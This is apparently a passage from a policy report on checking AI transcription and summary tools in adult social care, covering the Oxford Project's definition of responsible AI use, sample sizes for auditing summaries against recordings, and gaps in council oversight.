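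Councils can at least report new problems. SCIE's *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026) describes quarterly "AI practice surgeries", which the health department funds. Councils use them to compare difficulties and pass on any that need national guidance. This could work well for problems that councils have noticed.

### The Oxford Project and what care is for

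Most of these checks test whether a tool is secure, accurate or lawful. The Oxford Project, a collaboration that the University of Oxford hosted from February 2024, started from care itself rather than the tool. More than 70 people and organisations took part, including people who receive care, relatives, care workers, providers and technology companies. They worked by co-production, which means people with experience of receiving care help to write the result as equals, rather than only being consulted on a draft.

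Separate groups of care workers, providers, suppliers and people with lived experience each produced a document, and another group examined the results together. The organisers set special terms for technology companies on the steering group so that none gained a commercial advantage. They launched joint guidance and a call to action at a summit in March 2025. The University of Oxford's *AI in Social Care Summit* puts attendance at 150. Care Talk's *A Call to Action on the responsible use of AI* also reports a pledge for suppliers to sign.

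Their central claim is that nobody can judge whether a use of AI is responsible without first asking what care is supposed to do for people. They define responsible use of AI in care as use that supports the values of care and doesn't undermine, harm or unfairly breach them. Those values are human rights, independence, choice and control, dignity, equality and wellbeing.

The Oxford definition changes what a pilot should measure. Suppose a transcription tool is 99% accurate and saves two hours per assessment, but Ruth says less because she dislikes being recorded. The pilot has succeeded by the usual measures but may have failed by the Oxford definition, because she has less control over what goes into her own assessment. The council would discover this only by asking her.

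The definition lists values without ranking them, so it doesn't settle cases like Frank's night-time walks, where his independence conflicts with his wellbeing. The phrase "unfairly breach" also implies that some breaches are fair, but the definition doesn't specify who decides. Perhaps no definition could do more, since people who receive care disagree about these things as much as everyone else. The definition is still useful because a council has to name what it is giving up. A pledge also depends on the supplier's willingness to keep it.

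The project learned how care workers use generative AI, which official checks tend to miss. Many told the researchers that they weren't using it yet, partly because they didn't know their employer's policy. Those who did use it often had English as a second language and wanted help writing care plans and notes. Some also used it to look up what a person's symptoms might mean. A ban would take useful help away from workers writing in a second language, and a policy that covered only care plans wouldn't address looking up symptoms.

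The September guidance directs providers to the Oxford material, so it now has some official backing.

### How many summaries to check

Checking a sample of the tool's work is the most direct test of its accuracy, and a council can do it without the supplier's help. But a small sample can make the tool seem more accurate than it is.

Suppose a council carries out 3,000 assessments a year with a tool that omits a critical need from 2% of its summaries. That affects 60 people. The council picks summaries at random and compares each with the recording. If *p* is the share of faulty summaries and *n* the number checked, then

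chance of finding none = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 50 summaries this is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

| Summaries checked | Chance of finding no omission | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 50 | 36% | 64% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |
| 149 | 5% | 95% |

If a tool leaves something out of 2% of its summaries, a manager who checks 50 of them will find nothing wrong more than a third of the time. Even if the rate were 5.8%, which would affect 174 people a year, she would find nothing wrong in one out of every 20 such checks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one omission at the 2% rate, she needs to check 149 summaries, or 186 if she overlooks one omission in five.

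Checking 149 summaries at 45 minutes each would take about 112 hours, or three weeks of one person's time. If the tool saves only one hour per assessment, it saves 3,000 hours a year, and the audit would use less than 4% of them.

An average can also hide a group for whom the tool works badly. Suppose one person in ten has slurred speech, and the tool omits a critical need for 11% of them and 1% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 2%. A random sample of 149 would include only about 15 people with slurred speech, too few to estimate their error rate reliably. If the council instead checked 26 summaries from that group alone, it would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such omission. It would need a larger sample to measure how often they occur.

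The audit requires someone other than the social workers to choose the cases, since people tend to hand over their best work. It also requires the recordings, so a council that normally deletes them immediately might keep a random few for a month, with permission.

An audit's findings also depend on which version the auditor reads. The tool's original drafts show how often it makes errors, while the final records show how many errors remain after social workers have reviewed the drafts. If omissions occur in 2% of drafts and 1.5% of final records, social workers are catching a quarter of them. A council that checked only final records couldn't tell whether a low error rate was due to a good tool or to careful review.

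### Matching the checks to the failures

| What goes wrong | Check most likely to catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier keeps recordings for years | Data protection impact assessment | Nobody confirms the supplier's answers |
| A draft mentions suicidal thoughts that nobody expressed | The social worker's review | She has two minutes |
| Summaries sometimes omit a critical need | Random audit against recordings | The sample is small, or the recordings are gone |
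| Women's needs sound milder than men's | Equality impact assessment with a paired test | The council predicts the effect and doesn't test it |
| Every resident's plan says much the same | A care home inspection | The inspector reads one plan, which looks fine |
| Staff use alerts to keep Frank in bed | An inspector who talks to Frank and watches a night shift | The home shows its falling number of falls |

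Some failures have no reliable check, such as when a supplier doesn't name the model behind its tool. A council that doesn't know which model it is using can't apply anyone else's research to it, including Rickman's. Courts have been stricter about opaque tools. The Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer article on the Cornwall case mentions *Abbott v MOD* (2026), in which a judge gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool because nobody could establish how it had reached its results. A draft assessment is easier to question than that evidence because someone can compare it with the conversation, but the comparison won't reveal a bias that shows up only across hundreds of people.

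A tool can also change after purchase, when the supplier replaces the model that the council assessed and piloted. If the omission rate rose from 2% to 4%, a yearly audit of 149 summaries would typically find six omissions instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The council would do better to run a fixed set of recordings through each new version. If real assessments are too sensitive, staff could act them out for the recordings. Because the conversations stay the same, any need that disappears from a summary is easy to see. But this depends on the supplier announcing the change, which it doesn't have to do unless the contract requires it.

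The largest gap is that none of these checks would show whether people get fewer hours of help once a council starts using the tool. Data protection assessments cover Ruth's information, audits cover her record, and pilots mostly cover her social worker's time. The council already holds most of what it would need to check for a fall in hours. It could introduce the tool in half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare the two groups on the average number of outcomes that people are recorded as unable to achieve, then on the hours they get. If the average number of outcomes was 4.1 in the teams without the tool and 3.7 in the teams with it, someone would need to visit a few of those people and ask what they can't do.
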